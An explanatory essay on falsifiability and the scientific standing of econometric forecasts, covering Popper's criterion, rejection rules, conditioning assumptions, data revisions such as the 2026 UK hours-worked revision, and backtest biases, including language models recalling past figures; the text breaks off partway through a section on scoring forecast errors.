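# Falsifiability, forecasting track records and the scientific standing of econometric models

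## Econometric models, their forecasts and falsifiability

An econometric model is one or more equations about the economy whose coefficients economists estimate from data. Central banks, finance ministries and private firms use such models to forecast growth, inflation and exchange rates, and to work out what a change in taxes or interest rates would do. The St. Louis Fed's *Modeling the U.S. Economy* (2026) says economic models help economists "forecast and understand the economy".

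Forecasting and understanding do not always go together, and economists have long disagreed about what poor forecasts imply about a model's value as an explanation. Much of the debate uses terms from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a claim is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. Applying this standard to economic forecasts takes some care because most have a margin of error, and no single outcome strictly contradicts such a forecast.

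### A forecast from one equation

An autoregressive (AR) model forecasts a variable from its own past values alone. For annual inflation, looking back one year, it is

π(t) = a + b × π(t−1) + u(t)

where π(t) is inflation in year t, a and b are the coefficients, and u(t) is whatever part of this year's inflation last year's figure leaves unexplained. To estimate a and b, an economist takes a run of past data, say fifty years, and pairs each year's inflation with that of the year before. Plotted on a graph, the pairs form a cloud of points. The estimates are the intercept and slope of the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between points and line as small as possible.

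Suppose the estimates are a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, and the leftover gaps have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. (These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.) If inflation this year is 4%, the forecast for next year is 0.8 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2%. If inflation turns out to be 2.5%, the forecast error (the outcome minus the forecast) is −0.7 percentage points, which means the forecast was too high.

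The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. For a two-year horizon, the forecaster puts the one-year forecast of 3.2% back into the equation and gets 0.8 + 0.6 × 3.2 ≈ 2.7%. The three-year forecast is 2.4%, and forecasts for later years keep falling towards 2%, the value at which the equation returns the same number that was put into it. The expected size of the error, called the standard error of the forecast, rises from 1 point at one year to about 1.17 at two, because six tenths of the first year's surprise carries over into the second year and a new surprise is added. An error of 1.5 points is therefore larger relative to the standard error at one year than at two.

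*Autoregressions*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, fits a one-lag equation to US GDP growth and forecasts growth of about 2% for the first quarter of 2013. Actual growth was about 1.1%, an error of −0.9 points by the convention used here. (The chapter subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so its error is positive.) The chapter calls this error "quite large", but the unexplained part of growth in the equation has a standard deviation of 3.16 points, so the miss was less than a third of a standard error and ordinary for this model. The forecast's weakness is its imprecision. Two standard errors either side of 2% is a range from about −4% to 8%, which includes both a sharp contraction and a boom.

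### The main families of model

A vector autoregression extends the same idea to several variables that forecast one another. In a model of inflation, growth and an interest rate, each variable has its own equation, which contains past values of all three. With four lags, the number of coefficients rises from 39 for three variables to 410 for ten. Economic theory contributes little to such a model beyond the choice of variables.

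The large Keynesian systems go back to the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who built the first one for the Netherlands in the 1930s, and to Lawrence Klein in the United States. Some grew to hundreds or thousands of equations. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) sorted the relations in quantitative economic models into bookkeeping identities (total spending is price times quantity), technical relations (such as how much output a given amount of labour and machinery yields), and relations that describe people's decisions (such as how much of their income they spend). Most of the economics is in the relations that describe decisions, and most of the potential for error is there too.

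Economists build a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model by assuming that households and firms pursue stated goals over time, under stated constraints and with stated expectations about the future. They derive the equations for spending, pricing and hiring from those assumptions. Random shocks then disturb the model economy. Many central banks use DSGE models. Part of their appeal came from Robert Lucas's 1976 objection that the coefficients of the older Keynesian systems would shift whenever policy changed. Both Keynesian systems and DSGE models, unlike AR models, are structural, meaning that their equations are supposed to describe how households, firms and governments behave.

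### Popper's criterion

Popper (1957), in the lecture *Science*, traced the falsifiability criterion to a contrast he noticed in Vienna in 1919 between Einstein's theory of gravitation and Alfred Adler's psychology. Einstein's theory implied that light passing close to the sun would bend, so that stars near the sun's edge would appear slightly displaced in a photograph taken during an eclipse. Arthur Eddington's expedition found the displacement. If it had been definitely absent, the theory would have been refuted. Adler's psychology faced no comparable risk of refutation. If one man pushed a child into the water to drown it and another gave his life trying to save the child, Adler's theory could attribute both acts to feelings of inferiority. Popper could think of no human behaviour that the theory could not explain, and he considered this a defect, while Adler's admirers considered it a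 strength.

He concluded that a good scientific theory forbids certain things from happening, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. The same is true of forecasts. "Inflation will ease unless new pressures emerge" is compatible with any figure the statistics office might publish. "Inflation next year will lie between 1% and 3%" rules out every figure outside that range, and "between 1.8% and 2.2%" rules out more. The GDP equation above rules out very little because its range spans twelve points.

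A forecast of 2% is falsifiable even if it comes true, because a different outcome would have contradicted it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a single genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal law, but in practice the observation may be biased or badly measured, and scientists often keep a theory despite anomalies. For that reason, Popper wanted the parties to agree beforehand which observations would count as a refutation.

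### When the forecast carries a probability

The falsifiability criterion is hard to apply to statements of probability, as Popper (1959) acknowledged in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, a translation of his 1934 German book. If a coin is fair, the probability of twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, which is small but not zero, and such a run is to be expected in a long enough series of tosses. No finite record of tosses contradicts the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Popper wrote that "probability hypotheses do not rule out anything observable" and conceded that this looked fatal to his whole approach, since physicists use such hypotheses all the time and know well enough when to drop one.

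Econometric models are in the same position. If the surprise u(t) in the inflation equation follows a normal distribution (the usual bell curve), then every rate of inflation has some probability, and a defender can attribute any failed forecast to bad luck. Popper showed that chance can account for everything if it is allowed without limit. If particles move at random, for example, there will eventually be a stretch of time in which all of them happen to move as the law of gravity requires.

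He proposed that scientists agree, as a matter of method, not to explain a reproducible regularity as a series of accidents. They accept that rare deviations happen, even repeatedly, but treat any deviation that recurs predictably, for instance always in the same direction, as forbidden. This rule makes probability statements falsifiable because it prohibits certain outcomes, which the statements alone do not.

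Haavelmo reached much the same conclusion within economics. Economists of his day built theories from exact equations, compared them with data and judged the agreement "good" or "bad", and many considered explicit probability models improper. Haavelmo objected that exact equations never fit the facts exactly, and that calling them "almost true" is meaningless unless the economist specifies in advance, as part of the model, how large a discrepancy is admissible and how large is practically impossible. He also rejected the claim that probability cannot apply to economic data because one year's figure depends on the last. He argued that an economist can treat the entire series as a single draw from a joint distribution of many variables and test hypotheses about that distribution.

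Haavelmo took his rule for rejecting hypotheses from the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. In their method, the investigator decides before seeing the data which set of outcomes will lead to rejection. The outcome must be unlikely to fall in this set if the hypothesis is true, and as likely as possible to fall in it if the hypothesis is false.

An improbable outcome is not enough by itself to reject a hypothesis. Mayo (2018) points out in *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* that any outcome, described in enough detail, has a tiny probability even under a true hypothesis. If a model forecasts inflation of 2% with a standard error of 1 percentage point, the probability that inflation comes out at 2.0%, to one decimal place, is just under 4%. A rule of rejecting the forecast whenever the outcome had a probability below 5% would therefore reject it even when it was exactly right. The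 rule has to use the probability of a whole region, such as all outcomes at least a certain distance from the forecast.

### A forecast of 2% and an outcome of 5%

Suppose inflation is 2% this year. The equation above forecasts 0.8 + 0.6 × 2 = 2% for next year, with a standard error of 1 percentage point. If inflation turns out to be 5%, the error is +3 points, or three standard errors. If the errors are normally distributed, a miss at least that large in either direction has a probability of 0.27%, or about 1 in 370. Whether this miss counts as a rejection of the equation depends on the rule used.

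| How often the rule rejects a true forecast | Outcomes that pass | An outcome of 5% | How often the rule rejects if inflation in fact centres on 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% to 3.96% | rejected | 52% |
| 1% | −0.58% to 4.58% | rejected | 28% |
| 0.1% | −1.29% to 5.29% | passes | 10% |

A forecaster who picks the rule after seeing the 5% outcome can get either verdict. The last column shows how often each rule would catch a badly wrong equation. If inflation really centres on 4%, the strictest standard of proof catches the fault one time in ten, and even the 5% rule does so only about half the time. One good forecast therefore proves very little, because, as Spanos (2008) argues in *Theory Testing in Economics and the Error Statistical Perspective*, passing a test is poor evidence for a hypothesis when the test had little capacity to detect that it was wrong.

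Popper thought the exact threshold hardly mattered, and he was right about his main example, the pressure of a gas. That pressure results from so many molecular collisions that making the threshold ten times stricter scarcely changes the range of permitted readings. The threshold matters more for a single inflation figure. The permitted range grows from about 4 points in the top row of the table to more than 6 in the bottom row, which is enough to change the verdict from rejection to non-rejection.

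The stated margin of error is as much a part of the claim as the 2%. With a standard error of 3 points, the same outcome would be an unremarkable miss of one standard error, but the forecast would have ruled out much less. The shape of the error distribution matters too. Under a fat-tailed alternative with the same standard deviation (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), a miss of three standard errors or more has a probability of about 1.4%, or 1 in 72, some five times the figure under the normal distribution. The outcome of 5% therefore counts against the equation together with its assumptions about errors and any auxiliary assumption used to get the forecast, but does not by itself show which of these is at fault.

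The number of forecasts also matters. A true model tested forty times under the 5% rule, with independent errors, has an 87% chance of failing at least once. Even a miss of three standard errors has about a one in ten chance of occurring at least once in forty forecasts. A critic who picks the worst year from a long record and judges it by a rule meant for one forecast therefore risks rejecting a true model, which is the opposite mistake to that of a forecaster who blames bad luck when the model is wrong.

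Popper's ban on systematic deviations provides a more useful test here than the size of any single error. Eight one-year forecasts in a row could each be about 1 point too low without any of them breaking the 5% rule. But if positive and negative errors are equally likely and independent, the chance that all eight fall on the same side is only 1 in 128. Economists cannot rerun 2022 the way a physicist can repeat an experiment, so successive forecasts from the same model are about as close as they get to reproducibility.

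### Accuracy, description and scientific practice

Even a clear rejection leaves open what has failed. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the forecasts were accurate, whether the model describes the economy well, and whether the model's users are doing science.

We can judge a forecast's accuracy by comparing it with the outcome, without knowing how the economy works. The AR equation might forecast well, but it describes very little. The estimate b = 0.6 shows that inflation tends to persist, but doesn't show whether wage contracts, pricing habits or the central bank make it do so. Spanos observes that models built to fit the data have often given better short-term predictions while explaining very little about the underlying economy. He also considers good fit weak evidence for a theory, since rival theories can often fit the same data equally well. His own standard is "statistical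 adequacy", which means that a model's assumptions about probability hold for the data in hand. For the inflation equation, this would mean checking that the surprises look patternless, though an equation can pass that check without explaining why inflation behaves as it does.

Conversely, a structural model might in principle be right about how households and firms behave and still forecast badly, because it cannot foresee the shocks that hit them. Similarly, a correct description of a fair die gives each face a one-in-six chance but does not help predict the next throw. Popper remarked that what we lack in such a case is knowledge of the initial conditions, the exact position and motion of the die as it leaves the box. A defender of any failing model can blame unforeseen shocks, so this explanation is credible only if the model has passed other tests.

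Popper distinguished whether a practice is scientific from whether a theory is true, since science often errs and pseudo-science may stumble on the truth. He also thought that a theory's form does not settle whether it is scientific. Someone can hold even classical mechanics dogmatically, by insisting after every failed prediction that the measurements were unreliable or that the discrepancy will vanish with better understanding. He therefore proposed to define science by its methods, above all by a rule that no other rule may shield a statement from falsification. Mayo agrees that conduct matters more than logical form, and notes that on a purely logical reading any crazy theory would count as scientific once it was found false. She adds that people can go on using a falsified theory for prediction, or because nobody has a better one, without being unscientific, provided they do not cling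 to it as though nothing had happened. This qualification matters for institutions that have to publish a forecast every quarter.

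## Fixing what was forecast and what counts as the outcome

To score a published forecast, an evaluator first decides exactly what the forecaster claimed and which figure to compare it with. Either decision can change the verdict, and both are easiest to get wrong or manipulate once the outcome is known.

### The claim

In July 2020 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the UK government's official economic forecasts, published a central scenario for the next five years. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) compares that scenario with what happened. The scenario put inflation in the financial year 2024-25 at 2.0%, and it turned out to be 2.4%, a small miss for a five-year horizon. But the scenario also had prices rising by 7.7% over the whole period, and they rose by 23.8%. The forecast for the annual rate was nearly right because the high inflation of 2021 to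 2023 had mostly passed by then. A scorer can use the annual rate to judge the forecast of where inflation would settle, but the scenario badly misled anyone who needed to know what things would cost in 2024.

Totals can hide errors in the same way. In the scenario, government borrowing in 2024-25 was £116 billion. The outcome was £152 billion, a gap of £36 billion. Spending was £216 billion higher than in the scenario and receipts were £180 billion higher, so the two errors mostly cancelled out.

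The period a forecast covers needs to be specified with the same care. The OBR presents its economic forecasts in calendar years and its fiscal forecasts in years running from April to March. The US Federal Reserve's inflation projections measure the change in prices from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next. When inflation is changing quickly, this figure can differ a good deal from the average inflation rate for the year.

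The date on which the forecasters stopped taking in news also matters. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, used financial and energy prices from the ten working days to 19 August, and its forecasters finished the economic forecast, before adding the effects of new Budget measures, on 8 September. In March 2026 energy prices jumped after the OBR had finalised its numbers, a few days before it published them. Counting the horizon from the publication date would mean blaming the forecasters for ignoring a jump that came after they had finished.

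A single-number forecast may also mean different things, such as the most likely outcome or the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of 2% inflation next year and a 30% chance of 5%. The most likely outcome is 2%, but the probability-weighted average is 2.9%. A forecaster who publishes the most likely figure every year in such conditions will be 0.9 points too low on average, even if their beliefs are accurate. The errors will look like the systematic deviation that Popper wanted to forbid, but they result only from the choice of which number to publish. The OBR describes its central forecast as the middle of a range of possible outcomes, which need not equal either the most likely outcome or the average.

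Finally, someone has to be responsible for the forecast. The forecasts in the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* used to represent the "best collective judgement" of the Monetary Policy Committee, the group that sets UK interest rates. According to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), the projections now start from a staff proposal, and a majority of the committee accepts them as a reasonable baseline. A track record that spans this change mixes two rather different claims.

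### Forecasts and projections

"Inflation will be 2.5% in two years" is a forecast. Adding "if interest rates follow this path" makes it a projection, and the path is a conditioning assumption, which the forecaster takes as given. Strictly speaking, if interest rates follow another path, no inflation figure can contradict the projection.

Most official forecasts are projections in this sense. The Bank of England takes its paths for UK and world interest rates, commodity prices, wholesale energy prices and the exchange rate from market expectations, and its path for taxes and public spending from announced government policy. Its staff point out that the resulting forecast may not be what the committee thinks most likely. The assumptions can also conflict. If investors expect the government to spend more than it has announced, they will also expect higher interest rates. The Bank's forecast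 then includes the higher rates without the extra spending, so it understates growth.

The assumptions can be far from what happens. The UK policy interest rate averaged 4.9% in 2024-25, but the OBR had assumed 4.4% in its March 2024 forecast, 3.5% in March 2023 and 0.2% in July 2020. Government policy can also change after a forecast is made. The March 2024 forecast put borrowing in 2024-25 at £87 billion, £65 billion below the outcome. Receipts were within half a billion pounds of the forecast, so nearly all the difference came from spending, partly because a new government raised departmental budgets that autumn. The OBR has to take stated policy as given, so the part of the error due to that increase is hardly a failure of its economics. A later section discusses how to divide such an error between the assumptions and the model, which is possible only if the forecaster wrote the assumptions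 down.

A scorer can check an assumed oil price against the actual price, but some conditions are too loose to be useful. The OBR also describes its central forecast as conditional on the absence of positive or negative shocks. Since there are always shocks, a forecaster could use that condition to excuse any miss. To its credit, the OBR still publishes the differences between its forecasts and the outcomes, and accepts that better modelling or other data could have prevented some of them.

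The Federal Reserve's projections are a harder case because each member of its rate-setting committee, the Federal Open Market Committee, submits numbers that assume the interest-rate policy he or she considers appropriate. In *Why the Fed's Published Inflation Forecasts Are Meaningless—Or Worse*, Steil and Schuster (2026) find that the median inflation projection two and three years ahead is almost always almost exactly 2%, the Fed's target. They read this projection as "a declaration of where policymakers wish to take" inflation, and say that presenting an aspiration as a forecast obscures how uncertain inflation is and how officials would respond if controlling it meant job losses.

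The flatness of the numbers doesn't prove this by itself. The autoregressive equation in the previous section also gives forecasts that approach 2% as the horizon lengthens, whatever inflation is today, and a constant may be the best forecast anyone can make for a distant year. But the equation's 2% is a ÷ (1 − b) = 0.8 ÷ 0.4, and both coefficients come from past data. If the Fed raised its target to 3% tomorrow, the equation's long-run forecast would stay at 2%, while the committee's median would presumably move to 3% at its next meeting.

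Given the assumption of appropriate policy, 2% is close to true by definition, because most members would not consider a policy appropriate if it left inflation off target. The claim that policy can bring inflation back within two or three years could still turn out false, so "meaningless" goes a little too far. But Steil and Schuster are right that the number has almost no predictive content, because it hardly varies and so cannot distinguish years of high inflation from years of low inflation. The two- and three-year medians should not go into a record meant to test an econometric model, because they would score well in calm decades and badly in turbulent ones regardless of any model.

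### Who made the forecast

Forecasters rarely publish what comes out of the model. They adjust it first, usually by adding a number to one or more equations. Modellers call these numbers add factors or constant adjustments. With an add factor, the inflation equation becomes

π(t) = a + b × π(t−1) + add(t)

where the forecaster chooses add(t). Take a year when inflation is 4% and the equation forecasts 3.2% for the next. The forecaster knows that energy bills are about to go up, adds 0.5 points and publishes 3.7%. Inflation turns out to be 3.6%. The published forecast was 0.1 points too high, and the equation was 0.4 points too low. Someone who wanted to know whether to trust the forecaster would look at the first error, and someone testing the equation would need the second.

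A sensible adjustment like this uses information that the equation lacks, but other adjustments can hide the equation's faults. Arnold Kling, who once worked with large macroeconomic models, recalled in a 2010 post on Econlib that modellers constantly adjusted them to keep them "on track with the most recent data". If an equation's forecasts have been 0.5 points too low each year for several years, the forecaster can add 0.5 points to the next one, and the published errors become small and patternless again. The equation is as wrong as before, but the published record no longer shows the best evidence against it, a run of errors in the same direction.

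Kling concluded more broadly that the results of such models reflect only the modeller's opinion. He argued that about 80 quarters of data are too few to determine which of thousands of possible influences on spending belong in the equations, so the modeller has to choose. He added that he would have had to concede the models some scientific value if they had forecast data outside the sample well, but that they never had. This general argument is weaker than the one about add factors, because modellers who choose an equation by judgement can still test it fairly if they then leave it unchanged. If they can choose add(t) freely, however, they can get any forecast from any equation, so published forecasts alone cannot test the equation, whether they are good or bad.

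It would be hard even to say which model the Bank of England's published forecast tests. Statistical models, which extrapolate recent data and use surveys, produce the forecast for the first two quarters. After that, the forecast is organised around COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model. A second model derives variables such as unemployment from COMPASS output, and others inform the forecasts for wages and for the effects of credit conditions. Staff and committee members also add their judgement.

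For this reason the Bank's evaluation compares its published forecasts with those from a mechanical run of COMPASS, made without judgement, and with those of simple statistical models and outside forecasters. The published forecasts did at least as well as any of them over the past decade (a later section gives the figures). That result reflects the whole forecasting process, so COMPASS's own record has to be taken from the mechanical run.

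That run is a fair test only if it dates from the time of the forecast. The forecaster would save the model's code, the data, the conditioning assumptions and every add factor on the day of publication. A run made years later has an advantage even when it uses only the data of the time, because the model may have been revised in light of later events. The Bank's evaluation describes COMPASS by reference to a 2025 paper, and the latest version of the model has an improved treatment of energy, which the Bank introduced because of its experience in recent years. If staff ran this version, they tested the model on the 2022 energy shock using equations written with knowledge of that shock.

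### Which figure counts as the outcome

Statistical offices revise their figures, often for years. Each published version is a data vintage, and a forecast that looks good against one vintage may look poor against another. In the Bank's evaluation, the forecasts of growth and the labour market perform better against first releases than against later ones.

*Navigating in the fog*, by the UK think tank IPPR, assesses the OBR's productivity forecast. Provisional data for the second quarter of 2025 showed output per hour down 0.8% on a year earlier, but the recent data that were no longer provisional were exactly on the path the OBR had forecast in March. IPPR advised waiting because the series is revised so often.

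One argument for using the first release is that it arrives soon, uses the definitions the forecaster had in mind, and can't be affected by a later change of method that would turn a good forecast into a bad one. The case for the latest vintage is that forecasters are trying to predict the economy, and later figures contain more information about it. The Bank's staff lean this way, saying that later vintages may better reflect what they call the "truth". A compromise is to choose in advance an estimate published a fixed time after the period ends, such as two years. The scorer should name the vintage used. The OBR, for example, specifies that it used economic data released on 12 February 2026 and public finance data released on 23 April.

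Revisions to past data also affect forecasts of levels. Suppose a forecaster believes national income is £100 billion and predicts growth of 5%, to £105 billion. Income does grow by 5%, but statisticians then revise the starting figure to £102 billion. The outcome is therefore recorded as £107.1 billion, and the forecast of the level is £2.1 billion too low even though the forecast of growth was exactly right. Something similar happened to the OBR's March 2023 forecast. Later that year the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the economy had recovered from the pandemic faster than previously estimated, which raised both the starting point and the outcome.

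### The revision to UK hours worked

Labour productivity is usually measured as output per hour worked, so estimating it requires a figure for hours. For many years the ONS took this from the Labour Force Survey, which asks people how many hours they worked. Taylor (2026) explains in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* that this method overestimated average hours by a growing amount, which distorted productivity growth as well as its level. If the survey had overstated hours by a steady 5%, the level of productivity would have been too low but its growth rate would have been correct. The ONS (2026) acknowledged in June that falling response to the survey in recent years had also made the estimate of hours more uncertain.

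In September 2026 the ONS published a new method for estimating total hours, set out in *Component approach to measuring labour productivity, UK*. It combines separate estimates of jobs and of hours per job, drawing on household surveys, business surveys and administrative records. It ties hours to what employers report and makes explicit adjustments for annual leave, sickness, bank holidays, furlough and overtime. Total hours in 2024 were 18.5% above their 1997 to 2007 average on the old method and 11.1% above it on the new one. The economist Jessop (2026), in *Six questions and answers on the new productivity data*, attributes the difference mainly to people taking more holiday, and also to a shorter typical working week.

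Output hardly changed, so fewer hours mean higher output per hour. The figures above imply that productivity in 2024, relative to the years before the financial crisis, was about 6.7% higher than the old method showed (1.185 ÷ 1.111 = 1.067). Jessop's figures for growth in output per hour between 2008 and 2024, 15.8% on the new method and 8.7% on the old, imply a similar correction of 6.5%.

The Resolution Foundation's *Revision of labour* (2026) puts growth in UK output per hour between 2007 and 2019 at 1.0% a year, double the earlier 0.5%. The revision moves the UK from second worst in the G7 to second best. Taylor gives 1.3% instead of 0.7% for 2009 to 2019, a period that leaves out most of the recession. Growth still slowed markedly after the financial crisis, so the "productivity puzzle" that economists spent more than a decade trying to explain is smaller but remains.

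### What the revision does to the OBR's record

The OBR's best-known forecasting failure is about productivity. Through much of the 2010s it expected productivity growth to recover towards its pre-crisis rate of around 2% a year, but the recovery repeatedly failed to happen. The new figures make these errors smaller but move part of them to another line of the forecast, because output growth is approximately growth in output per hour plus growth in hours.

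The table shows this for an imaginary forecast of the decade to 2019. The productivity outcomes are the two ONS estimates. The forecasts and the output growth of 2% a year are round numbers chosen for illustration.

| Average growth, % a year | Forecast | Outcome, old data | Error | Outcome, new data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 |
| Hours worked | 0.5 | 1.3 | +0.8 | 0.7 | +0.2 |
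| Output | 2.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

On the old data, the OBR was far too optimistic about productivity and far too pessimistic about hours. On the new data, both errors are 0.6 percentage points a year smaller. The productivity forecast is still too high, but the error is only a little over half its previous size. The error for output does not change, so a critic who judged the OBR on output growth has no reason to revise that judgement.

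A forecasting record based on output per worker would barely change either. The ONS finds that growth in output per job and per worker slowed to about 1.0% a year between 2009 and 2019 on both methods. How wrong the OBR was about productivity therefore now depends heavily on the measure used, which mattered much less before September.

The OBR's published evaluations do not yet reflect any of this. Its June 2026 report took its economic data from February and warned that problems with the Labour Force Survey complicate the scoring of its employment forecasts, especially for 2023 and 2024. The ONS published the new hours data on 17 September, nine days after the OBR had closed the economic forecast for its October outlook, and made them part of its headline figures only on 17 November.

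The revision also shows that when the OBR corrected its forecasts for past errors, as forecasters should, it was responding partly to an error in the data. In November 2025 it cut its forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 percentage points, and the BBC's *UK growth forecasts lowered from next year* (2025) quotes its explanation that the expected rebounds after recent shocks had "not materialised". Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast* reports that the new path for trend productivity growth ran from 0.7% in 2026 to 1.0% in 2030. An eventual 1.0% still looked slightly hopeful against the old average of 0.7% for 2009 to 2019, but it looks cautious against the revised average of 1.3%.

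The OBR may not need to reverse the cut. Jessop points out that it could assume falling hours will keep offsetting faster growth in output per hour, which would leave its output forecast unchanged. The latest figures fit that pattern. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, with output up 2.0% and hours down 0.5% (McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles, 2026, *Q3 2026*).

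Measurements for recent years are also uncertain. Even output per worker, which the September revision barely changed, depends on the data source. Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026), in *UK national productivity trends*, estimate that it rose between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 by 2.8% according to tax records and by 0.3% according to the survey. They trust the tax records, which are the better source for the number of employees. A forecast of 1.5% for those seven quarters would have been too low according to the tax records and too high according to the survey.

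### Advance forecasts and backtests

An advance forecast is one that the forecaster recorded before the outcome was known. A model that forecasts one year ahead, once a year, needs twenty years to accumulate twenty results, so economists mostly rely on backtests, in which they simulate the forecasts a model would have made in the past. To backtest the inflation equation, an economist estimates a and b on data up to 1999, forecasts 2000, adds the actual figure for 2000 to the data, estimates a and b again, forecasts 2001, and so on to the present. This takes a computer less than a second. But the economist already knows what happened, and that knowledge can influence the test in several ways.

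One way hindsight can enter a backtest is through data revisions that nobody had seen at the time. A backtest that forecasts UK productivity from 2015 using the series published in November 2026 would start from recent growth of about 1.3% a year, but a forecaster in 2015 saw much slower growth. Using the vintage of the data available on each date avoids this problem, and the Bank of England's staff did so for the models in their evaluation. Archives hold old vintages for many series, though not all.

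Repeated use of the same held-back data can also make a test unfair. Economists usually fit a model to part of the data and test it on the part they held back. The first test is fair, but if the model fails, they may change it and try again on the same data. Suppose a model with no forecasting ability has a 5% chance of passing by luck. An economist who tries 20 independent models of this kind has a 64% chance that at least one will pass, and with 100 the chance is over 99%. After enough attempts, the economist has in effect fitted the model to the held-back data, even though no coefficient was estimated on them.

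The same thing happens across a profession, even if every individual is scrupulous. If a hundred researchers each test one useless model, and only the five whose models appear to work publish, readers see five successes and none of the 95 failures.

Advance forecasts protect against revised data and repeated testing, but not against selection. A firm with 32 models that guess at random whether the market will rise or fall can expect one of them to be right five years in a row, and can then show clients only that one. Public forecasters are less able to do this. The OBR, for example, publishes two official forecasts a year, and the law requires it to assess their accuracy at least annually.

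Even so, the OBR has some choice over which forecast to assess. For the five-year horizon, its June 2026 report concentrates on the July 2020 scenario instead of the official March 2020 forecast, which the OBR completed before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. The OBR considers the scenario a more meaningful basis for evaluation. That is reasonable if the aim is to learn how the OBR handled the pandemic, but it is the wrong choice for a record of how well official five-year forecasts perform, because unforeseen events are one reason such forecasts fail. The supplementary tables include the March 2020 comparison, so readers can add it to the record themselves.

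### Return predictors, retested

Finance has the best-documented case of backtest results that did not last. Economists have proposed many variables that supposedly predict the equity premium, the return on shares above that on safe assets. Dividend yields and interest rates are old examples. In *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Amit Goyal, Ivo Welch and Athanasse Zafirov retested 29 variables from 26 papers published after Goyal and Welch's equally discouraging 2008 review, along with the 17 variables from that review.

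For each variable, they extended the data beyond the original researchers' period and tested whether the variable still had a statistically significant relationship with later returns over the whole sample. They then tested whether an investor who estimated the relationship at each date using only past data would have forecast the premium better than one who assumed it would equal its historical average.

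More than a third of the 29 newer variables failed the first test, even though the sample added only a few years of data to the period in which the original researchers had found the relationship. Half of the remaining variables forecast poorly out of sample, which leaves at most nine or so of the 29. The authors judged that only a small number performed reasonably well on both tests.

Most of the original papers were not careless, and many reported out-of-sample tests. But those tests were backtests on data that the whole profession had been searching for decades, so selection is the obvious explanation. Another possibility is that the variable really did predict returns, and investors who read about it traded on it until the pattern weakened. The retest cannot fully separate a relationship that never existed from one that publication destroyed. The difference hardly matters to an investor,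 but it matters a good deal for judging the original research, because a finding that publication destroyed was still true when it was published.

### Forecasters that have read the answer

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, is trained on text that includes news reports and statistical releases. If that text runs up to 2024, it may include the inflation figure for 2021. A backtest in which the model forecasts 2021 inflation from the information available in 2020 may therefore test only whether it can recall the published figure.

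In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Alejandro Lopez-Lira, Yuehua Tang and Mingyin Zhu asked language models for past values of economic indicators, stock returns and other financial data, from before and after the date at which the models' training text ended. The models could often give the exact figure for dates before this cut-off, but not for dates after it. There was no clear pattern in which dates and series a model had memorized, so a researcher cannot simply leave out the contaminated ones.

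They also tried the obvious remedies. Telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date did not work; its "forecasts" remained about as accurate as its recall. Removing company names from a text did little good either, because the models were very good at identifying the company from small clues.

A language model that has memorized even some past outcomes can look more accurate in a backtest than it is. Suppose a model has no forecasting skill and misses inflation by 1 percentage point on average, the same as a simple benchmark. If it has memorized the right answer for 60 of 100 past years, its average miss in a backtest falls to 0.4 points. Its error would appear to be 60% lower than the benchmark's, but this advantage would disappear in real forecasts, where there are no memorized outcomes to draw on.

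Leland Crane, Akhil Karra and Paul Soto of the Federal Reserve found in *Total Recall?* (2025) that language models recall some recent statistics precisely and older ones less well, and that they tend to mix data vintages, blending the first release of a figure with its later revisions. The models were often right about when a particular statistic had come out. But across many series, on any given day, a model was likely to treat at least one unpublished figure as already available. A researcher who asks such a model to forecast as if it were March 2008 therefore gets a forecast informed by some later data, which the model can't separate from what was known at the time.

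How much this distorts results depends on the task. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025), Songrun He, Linying Lv, Asaf Manela and Jimmy Wu trained a series of models, each only on text that existed at a given date, and used them to predict the next day's stock returns from news stories. Trading on these predictions gave risk-adjusted returns comparable to those from a much larger ordinary model, and they concluded that the bias was modest in this case. That is plausible because few texts ever mention a one-day return on one company's shares. A country's annual inflation rate appears in thousands of documents, so the only safe tests there use models trained in this way or forecasts of events after training ended.

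## Scoring a record against a benchmark

Suppose a forecaster has used an econometric model to forecast annual inflation one year ahead for eight years, and recorded each forecast in advance. The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes and with a "no change" forecast, which repeats the previous year's inflation rate. The figures are invented.

| Year | Outcome | Model | Model's error | No change | No-change error |
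|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 1.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 2.2 | −0.4 | 2.4 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 2.4 | +0.7 | 1.8 | +1.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 | 3.1 | +1.9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 2.6 | 3.2 | −0.6 | 4.0 | −1.4 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.3 | −0.1 | 2.6 | −0.4 |

### The size of the errors

The mean error, or bias, is the average of the errors with their signs. The model's mean error is +0.19 percentage points, so its forecasts were slightly too low on average. Large errors can cancel out in this average, so a forecaster who is 3 points too high one year and 3 points too low the next has no bias.

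The mean absolute error (MAE) ignores the signs. If e(t) is the error in year t and T is the number of forecasts,

MAE = (|e(1)| + … + |e(T)|) ÷ T

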